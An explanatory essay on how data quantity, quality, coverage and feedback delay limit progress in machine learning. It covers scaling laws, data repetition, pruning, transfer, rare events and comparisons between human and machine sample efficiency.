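# How data supply and feedback loops set the pace of progress in machine learning

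## What the question is and the terms it needs

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs acquire a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These programs usually need far more examples than a person does. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. The best driving systems of 2022 needed millions or billions of labelled examples and still drove less reliably than people, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), which sets out the views of the company's chief AI scientist at the time. But each person has to learn to drive separately, while a company can copy a trained driving system into every car it sells. Each car can then send back records of what it encountered on the road, which the company can use to train the next version.

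Does cheap, plentiful data make up for how inefficiently models learn? Where it does, what then limits the pace of improvement? In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes an economic case that data does make up for inefficient learning. Nobody would pay to train a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer, but an AI developer can afford the equivalent because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The argument is strong for tasks that many people want done in much the same way. It is weaker where examples are expensive, slow to arrive or absent, and much of the disagreement about the pace of AI concerns how many tasks have this problem.

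### How a system learns from examples

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current systems, is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a modest-sized example, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. It had 60 million parameters and trained on 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. The program took 128 photographs at a time and computed, for each one, a probability for every category. The gap between those probabilities and the correct label is the error. A procedure called backpropagation worked out how the error depended on each weight, and the program shifted every weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error. Repeating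 this many times over the whole collection took five to six days on two graphics processors. Success meant performing well on photographs outside the training set, since a large network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, a failure called overfitting.

In supervised learning, a person supplies the right answer for every example. The labels for the 2012 network came from workers on a crowdsourcing site. These labels take work to produce, but each carries a fair amount of information, about 10 bits for a choice among 1,000 categories.

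Next-word pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, needs no human labellers. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and the token that actually follows serves as the label. The supply of training data is therefore limited by how much suitable text exists.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person. The model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Patel describes the method as a way of manufacturing data, in which developers use computation to find good attempts and then train the model on them, much as they would on text. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt took, and Patel says one common method uses hundreds to thousands of rollouts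 per task. The model must also succeed some of the time before training starts, or there will be no good attempts to find. According to Patel, this is why developers also pay human experts for large numbers of demonstrations.

### Samples, coverage and delay

A sample is one unit of experience that a system learns from, such as a token of text, a labelled image, a game or a user's click. Sample efficiency is how few samples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People can learn to recognise an unfamiliar written character from a single example (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*). The 2012 network trained on roughly 1,000 photographs per category.

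Coverage is the share of situations a system will face that appear in its data. A driving system with ten million hours of records from dry roads has many samples but no coverage of snow. People fill some gaps in their experience with general knowledge. As Meta AI notes, a teenager who has never driven on snow probably knows that it is slippery and that a car can skid on it.

Feedback delay is the time between a system's action and the signal that measures how good the action was. A search engine registers a click within seconds of showing a result, but a program that decides when to water a crop has to wait for the harvest. Its owner can run it on a thousand fields at once and collect a thousand samples a season, but each sample still takes a full season.

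A narrow system does one kind of task, such as driving, ranking search results or choosing between "principal" and "principle" in a sentence. Its data only has to cover that task, so data that is easy to get should help narrow systems most.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

A developer with too little data may be short of quantity, quality or coverage, and the remedies differ. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes this distinction and credits it to Herbie Bradley. A developer short of quantity needs more of what it already has, such as more articles like those in Wikipedia or more coding exercises at the same level of difficulty. A developer short of quality needs better demonstrations of the same skills, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. Filtering out poor material also raises the average quality, but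 it leaves less data.

Coverage is the problem when the skill is missing from the data altogether. Forethought's examples are operating the machines in a factory and building a financial model in a spreadsheet. A developer may hold thousands of finished financial models and still have this problem, because the finished models don't record the steps an analyst took to build them, which the system has to learn.

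For a driving system, another million miles on a familiar motorway adds quantity, replacing records of average drivers with records of careful ones adds quality, and the first thousand miles in snow add coverage. Those thousand miles may help more than the million on the motorway. More data of the same kind does little to fill a gap in coverage because trained networks generalise poorly to new domains. A network trained on chess generalises badly to Go, as Forethought points out, and training it on more chess will not change that. Forethought treats weak sample efficiency and weak generalisation as closely linked, since both leave a system weak wherever data are scarce.

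The categories overlap. Forethought counts harder coding exercises as an improvement in quality, but a harder exercise often requires a skill that the easier ones did not, which looks like an improvement in coverage. The categories are more useful for working out why a particular system has stopped improving than for classifying datasets. Forethought uses them to forecast that data shortages would slow a rapid acceleration of AI research without stopping it.

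### The early case for more data

The view that more data beats cleverer methods goes back at least 25 years, and the first large experiments already showed some of its limits. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted a better grammar checker and tried training existing algorithms on more text before designing new ones. The task was to choose the right word from a set that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than", and any well-edited text already contains the correct answers. They assembled a billion words, a thousand times more than the largest collection previously used for this problem, and trained four simple learners on growing portions of it. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text all the way to a billion words, so each tenfold increase added a similar gain. None of the learners was close to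 its best possible accuracy at a million words, the usual amount at the time. Banko and Brill concluded that researchers should put more effort into enlarging annotated collections and less into comparing algorithms on small ones.

The differences between algorithms also shrank as the text grew. Banko and Brill found that when one algorithm was wrong, another was right 26% of the time with a million words of text, but only 16% of the time with a billion. Letting several algorithms vote helped with small collections of text but hurt with the largest.

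These results depended on free labels, as Banko and Brill acknowledged, so they tested two ways of managing without them. One was to choose which samples to label. They ran a committee of ten classifiers on unlabelled text and selected the cases on which the classifiers disagreed most. They added an equal number of random cases, because the most disputed ones alone made the sample too difficult. For the same number of labels, accuracy was higher when the committee had a larger pool to search. The method works by raising the informative share, the fraction of samples that give the system new information. Collecting more unlabelled text can therefore help even when labelling is expensive.

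The other way was to use the committee's own labels wherever all ten classifiers agreed. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% with the original million labelled words to 97.2% after the committee had processed about 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% at 500 million. Training on correct labels for the full billion words gave 98.8%. Banko and Brill suspected that the automatic selection had skewed the sample, which is plausible because the cases on which ten similar classifiers agree are mostly easy. This is an early example of a problem that also affects synthetic data, meaning training data that a model or simulator produces.

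Eight years later, three Google researchers generalised the finding. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They also explained why machine learning had its greatest language successes in translation and speech transcription, even though these tasks are harder than sorting documents by topic. People translate and transcribe every day for their own reasons and leave the results behind, but few label parts of speech as part of their work. The paper advised researchers to use the data already available rather than hope for annotated data.

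"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" also makes an early argument about coverage. Much of what appears on the web consists of events that are individually rare but together common, so a collection has to be very large to include most of them. In one example, a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs worked poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on but well with millions, using the same algorithm. The article suggests that for many tasks, a billion or so examples cover nearly all the distinctions people care about. That is a bold claim, and it suits word choice better than driving, where a rare event can be fatal.

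The 2012 image contest extended the case to neural networks. Researchers had known the basic training method since the 1980s. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed the method's long failure to meet expectations to too few labelled examples and far too little computation. Until shortly before the contest, labelled image collections had held tens of thousands of pictures, whereas ImageNet held over 15 million. The annual contest on a subset of ImageNet began in 2010 and attracted more than fifty institutions, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In 2012, the winning network's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

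Method and computation must account for most of that lead, because the contest was designed to have teams train on the same pictures. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error was 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 (a trained person's is about 5%) and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. The standard training set did not grow in that time. Researchers had learned from a large dataset which way of learning was worth pursuing, and they then steadily improved their results with the same photographs.

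### If learners needed less data

Tucker and colleagues asked what would follow if that kind of progress continued. They write performance as a function *f(d)* of the amount of data *d*, and assume that more data always helps but that, beyond some point, each addition helps less. A gain in efficiency then works like extra data, either as a fixed bonus, *f(d + c)*, as when a system reuses what it learned on another task, or as a multiplier, *f(a·d)* with *a* greater than 1, as when better sensors make every record more useful. In both cases a given level of performance takes less data, which they call the access effect, and a given dataset yields a better system, which they call the performance effect. Machine learning then becomes more feasible in fields where samples are expensive, such as robotics and medicine.

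Tucker and colleagues only partly support the expectation that newcomers will catch up with data-rich firms as a result. A method that raises user engagement by 5% earns more for a firm with more users. A self-driving car has little market value below some threshold of reliability, and a general improvement may lift only the leaders over it. Small gains near perfection can also be worth a great deal. A system that succeeds 99% of the time completes an average of 99 tasks before its first error, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999.

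Tucker and colleagues leave open whether firms would then pay more or less for the next sample. Under the fixed bonus, its value falls because the firm is further along a flattening curve. Under the multiplier, they expect its value to rise because each real sample now has the effect of *a* samples. But this holds only if returns diminish slowly. The value of the next sample becomes *a·f′(a·d)*. If performance grows with the logarithm of the data, as in Banko and Brill's experiment, the flatter slope exactly cancels the multiplier. On the power-law curves that researchers now fit to language models, the value falls. So more efficient learning could weaken the incentive to gather more of the same data, while leaving good reason to pay for data on situations not yet covered.

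Small datasets risk poor coverage of rare cases, which large datasets include by chance. A developer who gets good test results from a small dataset may release a system trained on hardly any rare cases. Tucker and colleagues therefore advise developers to deliberately include such cases in their tests.

In 2020 there seemed to be no systematic record of how data efficiency had changed over time, and the trend is still disputed. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and attributes most of the progress to wider and better data, while Forethought calls the record for language models unclear. As part of his evidence, Patel cites a figure from the research group Epoch that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that rivals can collect a model's outputs through its public interface and train on them, but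 cannot copy its training tricks that way. The inference is indirect, since training tricks also spread through published papers and staff who change employers.

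## How performance grows with more data

In Banko and Brill's word-choice experiment, each tenfold increase in text added a similar amount of accuracy. That can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. For language models, researchers use a formula with a built-in limit, called a scaling law. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the best-known version to more than 400 training runs to learn how to split a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text.

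### The formula, term by term

The formula predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over many tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

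E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from a model too small to represent all the patterns in text. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The last two terms are power laws, so multiplying N or D by a given factor always shrinks the corresponding term by the same proportion.

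Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers, the formula gives a size term of about 0.08, a data term of about 0.16, and a total loss of 1.94. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%.

Halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, or about 12 times as much when β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, this would mean training on about 17 trillion tokens, which would reduce its loss only to 1.86. Halving the term again would take about 200 trillion tokens.

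Small differences in loss can still matter. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens using a similar amount of computation to Chinchilla. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla improved on Gopher by more than 7% on a broad set of exam questions.

### How far a bigger model can replace data

A developer who is short of data can train a bigger model instead, and the formula gives a limit on how much this helps. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget who makes the model 1% larger has to use 1% less data. The size term then falls by α% and the data term rises by β%. At the best split these changes cancel, so

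αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term. It can reach the same total loss with less data, D′, as long as its data term is no larger than the old sum:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β, which gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the constants above, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 8.5, compared with the best model for the original budget. A model ten times larger would need 3.7 times less data, and one a hundred times larger would need 6 times less. Despite using less data, these two models would take about 2.7 and 17 times as much computation to train. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a factor of about 10 for the infinite model and uses it to argue that size alone cannot explain why people need so little data.

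The original constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their refit gave α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original constants implied using about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit is consistent with the 20 that Chinchilla used. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors explained that the fitting program had stopped too early. With the new exponents, halving the data term takes 6.7 times the data instead of 12, so extra data helps more than the original paper implied. The infinite model's saving changes much less, from 8.5 to about 7.

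The starting model matters more than the choice of constants. Both figures assume a model trained at the best split, but developers now usually train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. Most of that model's avoidable loss comes from its small size. By the same arithmetic, an infinitely large model could match it with about 55 times less data under the original constants and about 165 times less under the refit. These numbers are rough, since the largest run behind the formula used about 500 billion tokens, but they do mean that a larger model can sometimes reduce the data needed by more than a factor of 10.

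### Where the formula becomes unreliable

The formula assumes that the model sees every token once, that new text resembles the old, and that the developer keeps the same kind of model and training method. It predicts average loss, which is only loosely related to performance on any particular task. The models in the 2022 study had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and even within that range the trend was slightly curved. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted different best model sizes depending on whether they used their smaller or larger runs. The data don't show what an infinitely large model would do.

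A further assumption is that model size and data affect loss independently, since the formula simply adds their terms. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two collections of runs, one with 404 models and one with 134. The formula was accurate for ordinary combinations of size and data. It was off by up to several percent for large models with little data and small models with a lot, and the infinite-model calculation is an extreme case of the first kind. They got better predictions by raising the sum of the two terms to a power *k*:

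L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On these two collections, *k* was 0.41 and 0.31. The original formula has *k* = 1, and the data from the 2022 study fit a value much closer to 1.

The new formula doesn't change the condition for the best split, so the earlier calculation still works with the new exponents. An infinitely large model would need about 7.7 times less data on the first collection and 2.7 times less on the second. Fitting the original formula to the same runs gives factors of about 14 and 8. The estimated reduction therefore varies fivefold depending on the formula and the training runs, but all four estimates are modest for an infinite increase in model size.

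The floor, E, is even less certain. Videau and colleagues' estimate of E on the first collection fell from 0.45 to 0.03 when they added *k*. None of their runs came close enough to the floor to locate it, so the fits cannot show how much of the remaining loss more data could remove.

### Training on the same data again

Developers can also reuse data by training on it for several passes, or epochs, though the risk of overfitting grows with each pass. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports results from about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. In one comparison, a model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

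They fitted a formula that converts repeated data into an equivalent amount of fresh data. With U different tokens and R extra passes after the first, the equivalent is

D′ = U + cU(1 − e^(−R/c))

where *c* is about 15. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5. No number of passes can be worth more than 16.

Those values are too optimistic for heavy repetition. In the formula, extra passes can at worst add nothing, but in practice they can make a model worse, as Muennighoff and colleagues saw in some of their runs, including one with 44 passes. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty to the loss to account for this damage. In its simplest form the penalty is proportional to R·N/U, so it grows with the number of extra passes and the size of the model relative to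 its data. They fitted it to hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and 6 billion different tokens.

The two formulas lead to opposite choices for a developer with spare computation. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting slightly more of it into extra passes than into a larger model, while Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger models and fewer passes once the budget is high. Lovelace and colleagues then used each formula to choose models and trained them. With 500 million tokens and their largest budget, the 2023 formula led to a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new one to a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a perplexity (e raised to the loss, so lower is better) of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one. This is good evidence for the penalty, although all of these models were small by current standards.

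*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) explains why studies had disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition. With the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed. Tolerance for repetition therefore depends on the amount of distinct text per parameter.

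Chai and Xiong also measured the value of repeated tokens by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token on its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about 2.7·(D/N)^0.24 passes, where D includes the repeats. That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. Loss was higher when a model repeated one portion of the data several times before moving to the next than when it spread the repeats out. These measurements come from models with at most 361 million parameters.

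### Getting more from a fixed dataset

Better training methods can reduce the damage from repeating data. Weight decay, the most effective simple method, makes memorising harder by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero during training. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times stronger than usual cut their penalty for repeating data by about 70%.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With ordinary settings, both extra passes over the data and extra parameters eventually made the model worse. Weight decay about 30 times the usual strength fixed this for the largest models, and loss then fell steadily as they added parameters. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling), which worked better than putting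 the same number of parameters into one large model.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Data the ordinary method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, one very large model | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Strong weight decay, many very large models | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The second and third rows are extrapolations to infinitely large models, and the third also assumes infinitely many of them. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the ordinary method does with 3.75 times as much data. Running several models for every prediction takes a lot of compute, but a developer can instead train a single small model on text the ensemble generates. One such model, an eighth of the ensemble's size, kept 83% of the improvement.

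Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The data exponent was between 0.23 and 0.24 for every method, so the better methods have the same effect as multiplying the dataset by a fixed factor. A developer who adopts them gets a one-time gain equivalent to having perhaps four or five times as much data, but halving the avoidable loss after that still takes 18 to 20 times as much data.

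In the same paper, Kim and colleagues also gave an existing model extra mathematics training on 4 billion tokens. An ensemble of eight such models scored slightly higher than a single model trained on the full 73 billion, which they describe as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of that gain came from ordinary tuning, because the comparison model kept the settings of an earlier study. Before ensembling, updating the model after smaller batches of text had raised the average score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

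Repetition can work even better late in training, when developers use worked solutions to teach a model to reason. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), with the number of training steps held equal, many passes over 200 solutions improved a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning more than one pass over a larger set. This may be because the model already has most of the knowledge it needs and has to learn only a way of working from the examples, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

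### Choosing better samples

The scaling law describes how performance improves when a developer adds data at random. One plausible reason the improvement is slow is that a model learns the common patterns early, so most later samples contain little that it cannot already predict. A developer who could pick out the informative samples should get better performance from the same amount of data.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) tests whether error can fall faster than a power law when a dataset is pruned, which means ranking its examples and discarding the least useful ones. In theory, a good enough ranking makes error fall exponentially with the size of the pruned dataset. Each halving of the error then requires adding a fixed number of examples, rather than multiplying the data by some factor as on a power law. In experiments with image classifiers on three datasets, including ImageNet,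 error did fall faster than a power law.

The benefit of pruning depends on how the examples are ranked. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example and keep the highest scorers fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, which is where the gains should in theory be largest. A set containing only high scorers can also misrepresent the task, as Banko and Brill found with their most disputed cases.

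Their committee of classifiers was an example of active learning, in which a developer uses the current model to choose which samples to label next. Pruning mainly saves computation, since the developer already has the full dataset, while active learning saves labelling, which can be the larger expense when experts do it. Both methods need a large pool of samples to choose from, so they are most useful when raw samples are cheap.

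### Using data from other tasks

The other way to get better performance from the same amount of data is to start with a model that has already learned something relevant. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained from scratch on a small dataset with models first trained on a large amount of ordinary text. When models were trained from scratch, making them larger eventually stopped helping because the dataset was too small. With pretraining, performance kept improving as models grew, though more slowly than it would with unlimited data.

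Hernandez and colleagues measured the benefit of pretraining by calculating how much extra data like that in the small dataset a model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. They concluded that pretraining in effect multiplies the small dataset. When data were scarce, the benefit grew as a power law in both model size and dataset size. A larger model can therefore reduce the data needed for a new task by much more than the earlier calculation suggests, because more transfers from its pretraining.

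How much carries over depends on how closely the tasks are related. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits results from a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a formula of the form

L = (pretraining term + G) · f^(−β) + E

where *f* is the amount of data for the new task. More pretraining shrinks the first term towards zero, but G, the transfer gap, stays. If G is small, a developer can replace most of the specialised data with general text. If it is large, the specialised data remains necessary however much pretraining the model has had.

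Computer code proved similar enough to ordinary language to replace much of it in training data. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on mixtures of English text and Python programs and tested them on 19 language tasks. Performance did not suffer until code made up more than half of the mixture. They estimated that doubling a text collection by adding code, then making four passes over it, would provide about eight times the original amount of useful data.

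### Why rare cases stay expensive

These methods help much less with events that rarely appear in the data. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each independent sample. The chance of missing it in *n* samples is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n, or roughly e^(−n/1,000,000). A dataset of a million samples therefore has a 37% chance of not containing the event. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million samples, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

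One example is rarely enough to learn from. If an event occurs once in every million samples on average, it takes nearly 16 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least ten times. Collecting 1,000 examples, about as many as AlexNet had per category in 2012, would take about a billion samples. If the event were ten times rarer, both sample counts would be ten times larger.

Real tasks also have many kinds of rare event. If there are a thousand kinds, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given sample, then about one sample in a thousand contains a rare event. After three million samples, about 50 of the thousand kinds will still be missing. It takes about 10 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing every kind. Real datasets often need even more because their samples are not independent, as when a thousand hours of driving are recorded on the same road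 in the same week.

Failures on rare events barely change average loss. A system that fails every time on a one-in-a-million event loses only 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy, so a developer watching the average could see steady improvement and miss the failure. Such a failure does little harm in a search engine but can be fatal in a car.

Neither extra passes nor pruning can help with an event that is missing from the dataset. Active learning can find rare examples in a large unlabelled pool, which saves labelling the rest, but somebody still has to collect the pool. Pretraining helps when its data included something similar. Otherwise the developer has to seek out the event or stage it, and the cost then depends on how hard the event is to produce, not on how rarely it occurs in ordinary use.

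## How much more data machines need than people

People handle many rare events they have never practised, and they learn ordinary skills from much less data than machines do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming they hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that rate gives 210 million words, close to his total. He estimates that frontier models, the most capable at a given time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a million-fold.

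| Training data | Multiple of a person's 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 |

"A million-fold" therefore means about 200 trillion tokens, and Patel gives no source for the upper part of his range. The small Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times a person's total. These ratios count each word as one token, but ten million English words make about 13 million tokens, so converting the human figure to tokens would lower every ratio by about a quarter.

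A larger problem with comparing the two totals is that a frontier model learns about far more subjects than a person does. Its text covers dozens of languages and much of what people have published on law, medicine and programming. Nobody masters all of that from 200 million tokens, so some of the extra text reflects broader knowledge rather than slower learning. Patel replies that a trained model still needs far more data than an educated person to learn one more skill. Developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples of a single skill, far more teachers than a programmer needs to learn another programming language.

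### Models trained on a child's share of text

An annual contest called BabyLM, which began in 2023, makes the comparison fairer by limiting models to about as much language as a child gets. Entrants may train their models on up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. The standard collection combines transcripts of adults talking to children with other dialogue, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles.

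*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that the models learn grammar surprisingly well. Each item in the grammar test pairs a correct sentence with one that has a small error, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. But they scored below both that model and people on reading comprehension and inference. On a test of everyday knowledge, most scored within a few points of the 50% that guessing would give. Another paper at the same workshop found that models of this kind were well behind children at understanding what a speaker implies.

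Ten times as much text raised the best average score on the language tasks only modestly, from 58.3 with 10 million words to 63.0 with 100 million. The higher score came from a version of the previous year's winner, which no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat. Many entrants presented the text in a planned order, usually from easy to hard, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the model or its training objective worked better. That counts against the idea that children learn quickly mainly because adults give them well-ordered lessons.

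Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the first BabyLM contest that a human-sized collection of text is enough for a model to learn robust generalisations about language, though not yet by mechanisms that resemble human learning. BabyLM added a multilingual track for its fourth edition, in 2026. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score on that track by 6 May was 80.75%, so models trained on this much text have not yet mastered even grammar. Still, most of a frontier model's trillions of tokens seem to go towards knowledge and reasoning, and a single ratio for "language" does not show this.

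### What people know before they start

Patel similarly estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager learning to drive, even if the teenager's first 16 years of physical experience count alongside the 20 hours of practice. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so including them lowers the ratio by a factor of nearly 5,000.

His other example is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar humanoid or robot arm within hours, while AI systems have not learned to do complex, open-ended tasks from millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. But the operator already knows what a cup is and how to pick one up, and has to learn only the controls. In both examples, part of the gap comes from what people knew before they began.

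Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this earlier knowledge helps people play. They built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids an enemy and spikes, collects a key and opens a door. Players got no explanation of the goal and no score. The researchers then made versions with the same layout and the same shortest route but fewer familiar cues, and recruited 120 new players for each.

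| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unfamiliar sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders are disguised and all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
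| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No visual cues about objects at all | 20 | 40 |

Specific knowledge helped players. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but when both were plain blocks only 42 of 120 players did. General assumptions helped more, and players lost the most time when they could no longer assume that whatever stands out is worth visiting, or that things that look alike behave alike. In the last version they moved almost at random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Because of these dropouts, the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

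Forty people finished a smaller game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played a version with unfamiliar textures and took about two minutes and 6,500 presses. A reinforcement learning program took about 4 million inputs on each version, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed in the familiar game and about 600 times as many as they needed in the unfamiliar one.

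Removing these cues only halved the gap. But the players still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves a character left. When either rule was reversed in the larger game, people took about three minutes to finish. When Dubey and colleagues removed the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the controls together, they could hardly finish the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. No experiment can remove everything an adult knows, so these results give a minimum estimate of how much that knowledge helps.

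Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people assumed that reaching a princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and collected almost four times as much reward.

### Whether evolution did the training

Some of what people know may be innate, so a fair count of their data might include their ancestors' experience, with evolution as the equivalent of a model's pretraining. Patel objects that the genome is too small to store a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it is about 750 megabytes, because each of its roughly three billion letters is one of four and so takes only 2 bits. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his rough figure for the current frontier, takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, nearly 7,000 times as much. He suggests that evolution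 instead found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue, and that the equivalent of training happens during a person's life.

The genome is too small to hold most of what adults know, but it could still give people a large head start, because a small amount of information can save a lot of learning. The machine in the small game had two features that take little code to specify. One was a built-in reward for reaching unfamiliar states, a simple form of curiosity. A standard program without it was not close to finishing after 10 million steps. The other was a network that treated a visual pattern the same way wherever it appeared on the screen. Dubey and colleagues think this is why the machine needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, although removing the other cues made no clear difference.

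Research on infants fits this account. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they usually can't recognize particular objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that their adult players did worst without the knowledge that babies show earliest. Innate knowledge should appear early, though two months is also enough time for some learning.

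### What the senses add

A child learns the word "hot" by touching things as well as by hearing people talk, so counting only words leaves out most of a child's data. Patel estimates that including the senses would bring a person's total by adulthood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If that total is 100 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens has had 1,000 times as much data as a person, compared with 500,000 times as much when only words are counted.

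Measured in bits, people may receive more data than machines. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The second eye adds perhaps 20%, since both see much the same scene. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds and has received about 2.4 quadrillion bits. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, has received 160 trillion bits. By this estimate, the child has had 15 times as much data as the model. The estimate is very rough, since LeCun has used a rate per nerve fibre eight times higher, and much of what a child sees is the same few rooms.

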